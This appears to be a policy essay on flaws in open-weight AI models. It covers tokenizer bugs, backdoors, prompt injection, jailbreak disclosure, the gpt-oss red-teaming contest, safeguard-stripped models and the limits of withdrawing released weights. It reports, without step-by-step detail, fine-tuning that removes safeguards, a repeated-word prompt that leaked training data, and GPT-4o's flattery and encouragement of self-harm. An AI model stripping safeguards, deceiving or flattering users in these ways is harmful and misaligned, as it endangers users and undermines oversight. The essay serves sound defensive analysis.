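It is also too simple to call a dangerous capability a defect, because defenders may need it. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in at the company because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the company's account, which Willison quotes. The investigators needed a model that could handle the kind of material safeguards are meant to block.

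An update that removes a model's ability to help with exploits could therefore leave attackers relatively better off than before. In the worked example, 950,000 holders install the new version, and some of them lose a tool for defending their own systems, while all 100 malicious holders keep the capability.

The same fact supports both sides of the debate. Critics of open weights can argue that a host can limit a capability to some customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, whereas a developer who publishes weights gives it to everyone. Supporters can answer that a capability with many honest users is a poor reason to keep a model from all of them. Even if no patch is possible, it matters how much good the capability does and for whom.

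### Whether the danger is serious and new

The lack of a patch is a reason not to release a model only if the capability is serious. One person with real help in making a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, while a hundred people generating unusually good junk email would only be a nuisance. The number of people able to use the capability matters too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open-weight models take so much expertise to run and fine-tune that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but Seger and colleagues warn that an attacker may need only a few answers from a model. They estimated that a 750-word prompt to the largest Llama 2 model cost at most six cents.

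It also matters whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If 90 of the 100 malicious holders in the example already had an equally capable model, withholding this one would stop at most ten of them. Researchers call the danger that a release adds "marginal risk". In OpenAI's tests before its August 2025 release, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have done little to limit attackers in that area.

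Schneier similarly argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that smaller open models can match the leading ones at hacking if they have a better harness, the software that controls how a model works through a task. The Czech company Aisle used a cheaper model with such a harness to reproduce the vulnerability findings of Anthropic's Mythos. If that holds generally, refusing to release one more model would protect very little.

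Hosted models can also provide the same help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, as well as from Llama 2. However, a host can stop offering fine-tuning, so an attacker who relies on a hosted model may later lose that help.

Comparing each release with what is already available also has a weakness, because every developer can cite the others' releases to justify its own. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify a publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. As another illustration, if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by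 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent, and none of the ten developers can take its model back.

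## The case for judging by the kind of finding

Supporters of open scrutiny usually have in mind a mistake that every user wants corrected, while critics have in mind an ability that some users want to keep. Both can be right about their own examples. According to a third position, whether public discovery makes AI models safer depends on what people find, because "flaw" covers things too different for a general answer.

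### Four questions about a finding

Most findings can be sorted by asking four questions. Swire, Shevlane and Dafoe, and the critics of open release each supply part of the reasoning behind these questions.

1. Does the person running the copy want the flaw gone?
2. Does a fix exist?
3. Can someone apply the fix where an attacker cannot undo it?
4. Does the report give attackers something they lacked?

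The answer to all four questions was yes for the Log4j flaw. Owners wanted it removed, the volunteers had a patch, attackers could not simply remove the patch from someone else's server, and attackers learned from the publication a method they had hardly used before. The news did harm, but it also got owners to install the patch. A report that helps attackers is much harder to justify when the answer to any of the other three questions is no, because there may be no repair to offset the harm.

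The table gives rough answers for seven kinds of finding in an open-weight model. Its last column shows what changes when the model stays on its developer's servers.

| Finding | Does the person running the copy want it gone? | Does a fix exist? | Is the fix beyond the attacker's reach? | Does the report help attackers? | What changes on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code or files shipped with the model | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually little | The developer installs the fix once for everyone |
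| Biased or unreliable output | Usually | Partly; it may take retraining | Yes | Little | The developer can go back to an earlier version |
| Insecure generated code | Yes | Partly; people can review and test the code | Yes | It tells them which mistakes to look for | The developer can improve new code for everyone, but not old code |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often, by showing a method that works | The developer can block a known attack for everyone |
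| Hidden backdoor | Yes, unless they planted it | Yes, if a clean copy exists | Yes, on the victim's machine | It may reveal the trigger to new attackers | Outsiders have less chance of finding it |
| Safeguard that users can bypass | Honest users often do; malicious users do not | Usually | No, if the attacker runs the copy | Somewhat, but they could also remove the safeguard | The developer can fix it for everyone |
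| Dangerous capability | Malicious users do not; defenders may not either | Uncertain | No, if the attacker runs the copy | Yes, if it shows how to bring the capability out | The developer can limit who uses it |

The answers depend mainly on whether the attacker is an outsider or the person running the copy. Someone who exploits a bug, a prompt injection or a backdoor is usually an outsider, and the person running the copy is a likely victim. When the finding is a bypassed safeguard or a dangerous capability, the attacker may be the person running the copy.

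### Errors in the files around the weights

People who download a model get its weights along with files that specify how to split text into tokens (the word fragments a model reads), which markers separate messages, and when to stop writing. Separate code does the calculations, and several groups may write their own versions. People can read these files and the code, so mistakes in them are much like other software bugs.

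Some of the best-documented repairs come from Unsloth, a project by brothers Daniel and Michael Han, who make software for fine-tuning. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight problems with Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. One was only a typo in Google's technical report, but others changed the model's calculations. A model tracks word order by numbering positions in the text, and one version of the code rounded these numbers so coarsely that positions 8190 and 8191 both became 8192. Some software also used the exact form of a mathematical function, but Gemma's weights required an approximation, as AI Engineer explains in an account of a talk by Daniel Han.

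Mistakes like these are easy to miss because the model still produces fluent text. When the brothers left out the marker that should open every text, Gemma answered a knock-knock joke with another "Knock knock". With the marker, it correctly replied "Gemma who?" Hugging Face added the fix for the position numbers to its library for running models. The brothers also submitted a fix for the mathematical function to the PyTorch version of Gemma, and were still preparing one for Hugging Face when they published their list.

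In January 2025 Unsloth examined Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Its *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that one file specified the wrong marker for the end of an answer, which left stray markers in the output. Willison, in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, recalls seeing these markers a few days earlier without knowing the cause. Another error could make a fine-tuned model write indefinitely. Training software fills out short examples with a padding marker and then ignores the padding. Microsoft's files used the same marker for padding and for the end of a text, so the software could ignore the endings too, and the model would not learn when to stop.

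The brothers' corrected version matched or beat Microsoft's on a public leaderboard. But they had also rearranged the model's internal structure, so the scores do not show how much the corrections contributed.

Microsoft adopted the corrections after testing them. A user asked in the public discussion, Hugging Face's *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, whether altering the markers after training could make the model stop too early or produce incoherent text. A Microsoft developer replied that this was one reason the company was taking its time. Another user complained in Hugging Face's *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that Microsoft had taken almost a month, and that many people now had a faulty copy they would probably never update.

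The worry about altering the markers was justified. The same Microsoft account later proposed on Hugging Face to reverse part of the correction. Phi-4 often ends short answers with the old marker, which the software no longer treated as a signal to stop. According to the explanation there, after the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model gave the old marker a probability of 0.72 and the new one 0.27. It could therefore give a correct answer and then add unrelated text until it reached the length limit. People could find the original mistakes by reading the files, but they had to run the model to see this one, because it came from the weights.

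OpenAI's gpt-oss models had similar problems. OpenAI supplied a program called Harmony that puts conversations into the format the models expect, but most other software uses a template instead. Unsloth's *gpt-oss* compares the two and finds that templates added stray blank lines and backslashes, and in some cases labelled the model's reasoning as its final answer. OpenAI's official files now include some of Unsloth's corrections. Corrections can be tiny. For example, Gallouédec's *Update chat_template.jinja* stops the template from adding a blank line when there are no tools to list. But even small differences may matter, because OpenAI warns that the models do not work correctly outside the Harmony format. Hugging Face's *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list* is an outsider's proposal to correct another mismatch, which its author says breaks gpt-oss on nearly every task that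 does not involve tools.

Some repairs don't go straight back to the original project, unlike the shared repairs Raymond describes. Unsloth found errors in the training code for Google's later Gemma 4 that pushed the loss, a measure of the model's mistakes during training, to between 300 and 400 instead of 10 to 15. Unsloth said the errors affected every software package and that training now worked properly only in its own. Being the only one with a fix is good advertising for a project that wants users.

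Still, these cases support the many-eyes argument quite well. Two outsiders repeatedly found mistakes that large companies had missed, and the companies adopted at least some of their corrections. None of the corrections required changing the weights, and hardly anyone had a reason to refuse them. In Hugging Face's *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, even users of a Phi-4 copy with its refusals removed asked for the fix. Such repairs are therefore limited as a safety measure, because they also make the model work better for malicious users.

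### Faults in what the model has learned

A fault in the weights is harder to repair, even if everyone wants it gone, because nobody can fix it by correcting one line. One outsider found that a compressed copy of Gemma 4, given long instructions and ten tools, got stuck repeating a single word in about 60 per cent of tries. In Hugging Face's *gemma-4-12B-it*, the finder offers Google the example as data for the next round of training and explains that it is not a bug report about any particular program. Users can work around the problem or fine-tune their own copies, but most will probably have to wait for a new version.

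Biased output can be worse in one respect, because the person running the model may not suffer from it. If a hospital's model reads scans less accurately for some patients, those patients bear the harm and the hospital may never notice. Stanford HAI gives racial bias in medical imaging as an example of an AI flaw, and says that people often can't discover such flaws until millions are using a model. This is a good reason to want many outside testers. Attackers usually gain little from reports of bias, and publicity may persuade a hospital to act when self-interest has not.

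When a model writes insecure code, it creates vulnerabilities in other programs. Suppose it often builds database queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a familiar mistake that lets the visitor send commands to the database. Programmers would want to know, and they can check the model's code with the same reviews and scanning tools they use on their own. But releasing a better model does not repair the programs the old one helped write, and there may be no list of them. Anyone who reads the report learns what to look for in those programs. This is close to the situation with Log4j, and the usual arguments for warning the maker first apply.

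Prompt injection is a clearer case of an attack from outside. The victim wants it to stop, and even a partial defence can stay in place. Hugging Face's *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* adds checks against hostile text to the gpt-oss template. The checks are on by default, but whoever runs the model can switch them off with one setting. Such a switch would make a filter against weapons advice almost worthless, because the person asking for the advice could use it. The switch does little harm here, because the attacker writes a web page or an email and has no access to the setting.

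A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, such as writing faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears. Owners have good reason to remove one, and they can go back to an earlier copy if it is clean. The person who planted the backdoor already knows the trigger, but others might learn it from a public report. Outsiders can study a downloaded model's weights for signs of tampering, which they can't do with a hosted model. However, strangers can upload altered copies of a downloadable model, so there may be more backdoors to find.

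### The same finding on hosted and downloaded copies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the developer of a hosted model can usually fix a "jailbreak", or way around its safeguards, after hearing about it. The same applies to other faults. In late 2023, researchers found that asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to repeat certain words a thousand times could make it produce fragments of its training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. According to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), they worked with OpenAI to fix the problem before revealing it. This was coordinated disclosure much as CERT/CC describes it. If people had been able to download GPT-3.5, the personal data would have remained in their copies, and the report would have shown each of them how to extract it.

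In April 2025, outside testers also found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

A malicious user who has downloaded a model can ignore the fix for a bypass. They may not even need the bypass, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguard. In that case, neither reporting the bypass nor fixing it makes much difference to what the user can do. Swire would classify such a disclosure as "public domain".

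But this answer doesn't apply to every open-weight model. Suppose a bank downloads gpt-oss and runs it as a chatbot for its customers. The customers have no more control over the weights than they would with a hosted model. If one of them discovers a phrase that makes the chatbot ignore its rules, the bank wants a fix and can install one that the customer cannot remove. Publishing the phrase before the bank has a fix could do harm. So for a given copy, whether the attacker is running it matters more than whether its weights are public.

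### The gpt-oss contest

In 2025, OpenAI paid outsiders to look for problems in both a hosted model and an open-weight one. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5, the hosted model, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI was still strengthening the model's protections, so it could use what they found. It offered $25,000 for the first complete success and accepted only vetted applicants and people it invited, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

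The search for problems in gpt-oss was more public. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced a contest with $500,000 in prizes on the day the company released the weights. Under the rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team could submit up to five new problems with the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, between 5 and 26 August, along with evidence that let others reproduce them. Suggested topics included deception, sabotage, leaks of private data, and models hiding their abilities during tests. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere scored each problem for its severity, the number of people it could affect, its novelty, how easily others could reproduce it, and how much the method taught them, but gave no points for repairs.

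The contest page listed 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, about one for every 27 people, though many of those who signed up may have submitted nothing. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a German machine-learning centre, gives higher figures of over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams. The centre's own team placed in the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning.

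Teams had to keep their findings private until the deadline, as they would under an embargo, but the contest's stated aim was to help shape the next generation of safety tools and benchmarks, not to produce a patch. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings. These can help developers build better models later, even if no one changes gpt-oss-20b. That is a benefit of scrutiny, but it doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

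The rules also barred contestants from retraining the model or altering its weights, which an attacker with a copy might well try first. OpenAI had tested this before the release by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data to produce versions that would not refuse requests. It found that even these did not reach the level its safety rules class as "high" capability.

Three outside groups reviewed the method, including METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. For instance, OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data to better match one of the biology tests. There were far fewer reviewers than contestants, but unlike the contestants, the reviewers examined the method while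 OpenAI could still decide not to release the weights.

### Where to send a report

Finding a flaw does little good if the finder cannot reach someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers who find jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to report them to AI companies.

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a graduate student at MIT, and other AI researchers proposed changes to how people find and report flaws in general-purpose AI. According to MIT News, summarising an article in Wired, they wanted a standard reporting form, infrastructure from large AI companies for outsiders to disclose flaws, and a system for sharing reports between companies. The scheme would also give outsiders permission to probe the companies' models. Stanford HAI adds that the form would come with guidelines for acting in good faith.

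By July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre had built a free working system, FLARE-AI, that prepares a single report for all the developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). They had examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that these collected different information and rarely shared reports with one another. Because attacks often carry over from one model to another, a careful finder may have to notify a dozen organisations, which can take a day or more. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

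FLARE-AI is meant for flaws of every kind, but it handles some of them differently. It uses the first answers to choose a procedure, then shows people only the questions that apply to their case, asking for from six to 30 pieces of information in all. It directs anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities and does not accept the material itself. In the demonstration, only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly.

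A shared reporting system suits a hosted model best, since one company can receive the report and repair every copy. For an open-weight model, the system could notify the developer and the companies known to have built on the weights, which would be useful for reaching the bank in the earlier example. But no one it notified could repair a malicious user's copy, and if the finding is a dangerous capability, sending the details to more recipients makes a leak more likely.

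### Anthropic's line between models

Anthropic takes a similar approach to whole models. In its July 2026 statement, it calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. Amodei, who wrote the statement, worries most about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, and says that danger is the same whether or not they release the weights. Amodei ranks the possible use of AI in cyberattacks and biological attacks second, and thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect.

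Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. Amodei also welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei wants testing to determine whether an open model adds to the danger and whether its developer can reduce it, so that neither question is "decided in advance". To be effective, the testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.

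The statement also disputes parts of that month's industry letter. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

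Testing before release has an advantage over public discovery afterwards because the developer still holds the only copies, so it can retrain the model, limit access to it or keep it private. All the answers in the table's last two rows are better before release. But Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails.

This omission matters because the best open-weight models may soon stop counting as harmless, if they have not already. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Kimi K3 had by then completed the government evaluators' simulated network attack once. If skill like that counts as a dangerous capability, Anthropic's support for harmless open-weight models may soon exclude the most capable ones.

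A more basic objection is that no test can sort capabilities into harmless and dangerous ones if the same skill serves both attack and defence. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as "closely intertwined", and leave open whether developers can limit one by filtering the training data without harming the other. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its analysis of Anthropic's statement, notes that open-weight models remain important for authorised security testing, where a company hires people to attack its own systems. Axios reported that Nvidia called open models "defensive assets, not liabilities" when announcing an alliance of companies in favour of them.

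The Next Web makes the related point that restricting a capable model removes it only from people who follow the rules. It notes that Anthropic argued much the same in June, when a US export-control order led the company to switch off two of its own models. Anthropic complained then that other companies' models offered the same capability. The two positions are compatible because a hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, can be withdrawn and restored with better safeguards, but marginal risk matters in both cases.

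The four questions show where this difficulty lies but do not remove it. Nearly everyone running a copy of a flawed template wants the bug fixed, but a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang both want AI models to keep their skill at building exploits. Biology may be easier to sort, because fewer people have an honest need for detailed help with dangerous viruses, but the line is rough there too. Astral Codex Ten describes how readily Anthropic's Claude Fable balked at biology questions, although the model has since become somewhat more graceful about them.

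A model can also leave the class that a test put it in. Casper and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune a downloaded model to add harmful capabilities as well as to remove safeguards. OpenAI tried to allow for this in its experiment with gpt-oss-120b, using training methods that few attackers could match in August 2025. But methods improve and become cheaper, so a later attacker may get further than OpenAI did.

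## Whether fixes reach copies already in use

A software fix helps only the users who install it, and people have measured roughly how many do. These figures are a useful comparison for AI models because they show how many users install a fix even when nearly everyone running a copy would benefit from it.

### How long software stays unpatched

Programmers who build Log4j into their own software usually download it from Maven Central, a public library of Java components. In February and early March 2022, two to three months after the patch came out, 41 per cent of these downloads were still vulnerable versions, according to HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 13 per cent, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* by Sonatype, the company that runs the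 library.

Both percentages measure downloads, not exposed machines. Automated systems fetch the same file again each time they rebuild a program, and some people download an old version to test the flaw. A server that nobody has touched since 2021 produces no downloads, so it isn't counted. The figures are better evidence that programmers kept putting a notorious flaw into new software for years after they could have stopped.

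A shortage of patches explains almost none of this. Across the wider set of components that Sonatype tracks, about 95 per cent of vulnerable downloads already had a safer version available, and only about 0.5 per cent had no fix. Programmers choose a component once and never look at it again, or it arrives inside another component and nobody is sure who should update it. Scanning tools produce long lists of flaws but don't show which version to install, and managers reward new features more than upkeep.

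Large organisations are slow to fix even the most important flaws. For its 2026 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists because attackers are known to use them. The organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to finish patching one rose from 32 days to 43, and there were more to patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs. It also sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in a gloomy interpretation, but the drop in the share fixed is large.

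### Attackers who arrive before the patch

A delay of 43 days matters more now than it would have in 2018, because attacks start sooner. Google's researchers found that in 2018 the first attack came an average of 63 days after a patch was released. By 2024 the average was minus one day, and they estimate minus seven for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figures mean that, on average, attacks began before a patch was available.

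This average covers only the flaws that attackers used, and a few exploited in secret for months can lower it considerably. Patches still protect people, because attackers reach many of a flaw's victims after the first attacks, as ransomware gangs did with Log4j.

The sooner an attacker starts after a patch is released, the more machines are still vulnerable. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 43 days, so that the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 2^(−t/43). An attacker who starts 63 days after the patch finds 36 per cent of the machines vulnerable, compared with 89 per cent after a week and 98 per cent after one day. Real patching is less regular, with a quick start in a crisis and a long tail afterwards, but an attacker who starts two months earlier still finds many more vulnerable machines.

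AI is not to blame for all of this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. The Verizon data also come from before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so patching was already falling behind before that surge.

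In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. In November, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a further update on how attackers misuse AI, described a set of AI tools that turns security patches into exploits. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, emphasises that no human was involved, and Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, emphasises that this is a worry for anyone who has yet to install the patch.

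Someone may have found the Log4j flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Finding a flaw this way used to take a skilled person, and few attackers would go to the trouble for a minor program, which gave some protection to owners who were slow to update. An experiment by OpenAI suggests that much of that protection is gone. Its AI system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits for them in 30 hours for $1.2 million, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). That is about one exploit every two minutes, at just under $1,300 each. An attacker would still need a way in, because these exploits only give full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access to it.

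Attackers may sometimes be able to find a flaw without seeing the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw that is still under embargo, more patches will come out after attackers already know about the flaw.

Software fixes often don't reach every copy in use. They reach the most copies when the maker controls them, as with a website, or can update them without asking, as with most web browsers. Log4j's developers could do neither. Much the same is true of AI models, since a developer can change a model it hosts but not the copies people have downloaded.

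### One model that could go back and one that could not

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and about three days after releasing it, the company began restoring the earlier version on its servers. Users did not have to install anything or agree to the change. Some had presumably enjoyed the flattery, and they lost it too. With the Log4j patches, by contrast, each owner had to act before their systems were fixed.

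The GPT-4o reversal took three days to begin. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, they would download it about 300,000 more times in that period. If OpenAI had found a serious fault, it could have deleted its own download page and asked other sites to do the same. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies stay in use.

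Controlling every copy has drawbacks too. The US export-control order of June 2026 required a licence for any foreign person's access to two of Anthropic's hosted models. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company can fix a hosted model quickly for everyone, but it can withdraw the model just as quickly, and here it did so because of one government letter, cutting off defenders who had come to depend on the tool. People who had built on a downloaded model would have kept working. This is a real argument for open weights, though it concerns reliability more than safety.

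The developer's control also lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief who copied a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, and that the developer could not recall the stolen copy, just as developers cannot recall published weights. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

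### What became of withdrawn models and data

When developers have tried to withdraw open weights, copies have generally remained available. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team released the language model WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before release. By then people had downloaded the files, and they reuploaded them to Hugging Face, as the licence allowed. Commercial hosting companies also continued to offer the largest version.

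As far as anyone knows, the copies did no particular harm. Microsoft had missed a procedure rather than discovered a danger, and the people who re-uploaded the model mostly seem to have thought it was good and wanted to keep it. The case is therefore weak evidence about the risk from such copies. It is good evidence of how quickly they spread, because a day was too long to prevent copying even for a model that had attracted little attention before its release.

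LAION, a German non-profit, compiled LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported finding more than 3,000 entries that appeared to lead to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the list down. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after working with child-protection organisations to find and remove 2,236 links.

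As a repair to a dataset, this was a decent result. Outsiders found the fault, specialists helped correct it, and anyone training a new model could use the corrected list. It also partly met the conditions for open scrutiny, since Thiel could examine the data only because LAION had published it. A company that keeps its training data private may have the same problem without anyone outside knowing.

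A cleaned list does not change a model already trained on the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was one of the models trained on images from LAION-5B. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safety measures. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted the model's Hugging Face page in late August 2024, almost two years after the release and with little public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working. Other users soon uploaded a replacement copy to the same site, most of them probably just to get their software running again.

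In this case, people made an effort to preserve the old copy because their own work depended on it, whereas old copies of Log4j survived because their owners neglected them.

Removal can be incomplete even when no honest user would want the file. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model pages on Hugging Face and found five models whose files hid a program for taking over Windows computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models. Ollama would have to remove that copy itself.

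A staged release can postpone the point at which a developer can no longer fix every copy of a model. The developer gives the model to a small group first, then to larger ones, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious turns up. Bengio and colleagues list this among the available precautions. If the Microsoft team had done it, dealing with the missed test would have taken only a few emails. However, a staged release helps only with faults that the early users find, and it ends when the weights go public.

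### Models with the safeguards taken out

Copies of a withdrawn model at least come from one known file. Many models on Hugging Face are altered versions of models made by someone else. Thousands of these altered versions have no safeguards, and several groups have tried to count them.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model pages and found a growing population of these versions. The security company ThreatDown found that the number of new ones per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. It counted more than 6,000 online, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, about seven times the monthly figure for gpt-oss-120b. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a total of more than 6,500 for July 2026.

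The six and a half thousand models counted in July are about 0.2 per cent of the site's total in November. ThreatDown has a commercial interest here because it sells protection against such threats. Both recent counts rely on labels chosen by uploaders, so they miss altered models without a label and may count one model several times if people have posted it in different sizes. Download figures don't show how many people use a model, since one program can fetch the same file repeatedly. Many users have no criminal purpose. Some want to write violent fiction, and others are tired of models that refuse harmless questions.

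*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) deals with the missing labels by mapping how models descend from one another. The map links copies, fine-tuned and compressed versions, merged models, and training datasets. Researchers can then use a known model without safeguards to help identify its unlabelled relatives. The map also shows why a recall would be so difficult. A developer who withdrew the original would also have to trace compressed copies, merged models, and new models trained on its output.

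Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which the uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still on the site a month later, behind a page of conditions users had to accept. Similar models from other people also remained, including one whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

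The company may have judged the advertisement more than the model. It probably couldn't easily judge anything else, because the rule is about what a model is designed for, and a criminal and a novelist could have made two files that behave almost identically. But such a rule is easy to satisfy by rewriting the description.

Removal has also been inconsistent for models whose purpose was clear. After the newsletter Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, the company took down some of them, left others up, and did not ban the most active uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A stricter host could remove more of the copies on its own site, because these failures come from effort or policy rather than technology.

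The concern about GLM-5.3 is that it can build exploits as well as discuss hacking. Stokel-Walker reports that in tests Anthropic published in September, it built a working exploit for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts, and complied with every harmful request in a separate set once its restrictions were removed. An attacker can make many attempts. If each had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, ten would give a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, although in practice a model that fails once on a flaw is more likely to fail on it again.

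### Whom a withdrawal stops

The usual reply is that an incomplete withdrawal can still be worth making. Bengio and colleagues think that removal by a host is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly says that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everybody.

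Suppose 100 malicious people have a model when its developer withdraws it, and another 100 would have downloaded it over the following year. If withdrawal deters 80 of the second group, 120 people end up with the model instead of 200. That 40 per cent reduction is worthwhile, since deleting a page takes little effort. But the first 100, who include the people keenest to get the model, still have their copies.

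How much taking a model down helps depends on who does the harm. Large numbers of people with little skill or commitment make sexual deepfakes of classmates or colleagues, and many of them would give up if a search turned up nothing. Taking those models down is worthwhile even if copies survive, because each person who gives up spares a victim, but leaving half of them up loses much of the benefit. An attack with a pathogen would more likely come from a few people prepared to spend months on it, so deterring 80 casual users would do little to prevent one.

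Software patches show the same pattern, except that they go to potential victims rather than attackers. Each installation protects someone, so a patch that reaches 87 per cent of new downloads provides most of its benefit. A withdrawal that reaches 87 per cent of would-be attackers may prevent most of the harm or hardly any, depending on how much harm the rest can do.

### Whether old models stop mattering

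Eiras and colleagues suggested that time would help, since attackers will prefer newer models and the newer ones will be better monitored. They are very likely right about what attackers will prefer, since few people with a choice would use a 2023 language model to write an exploit today.

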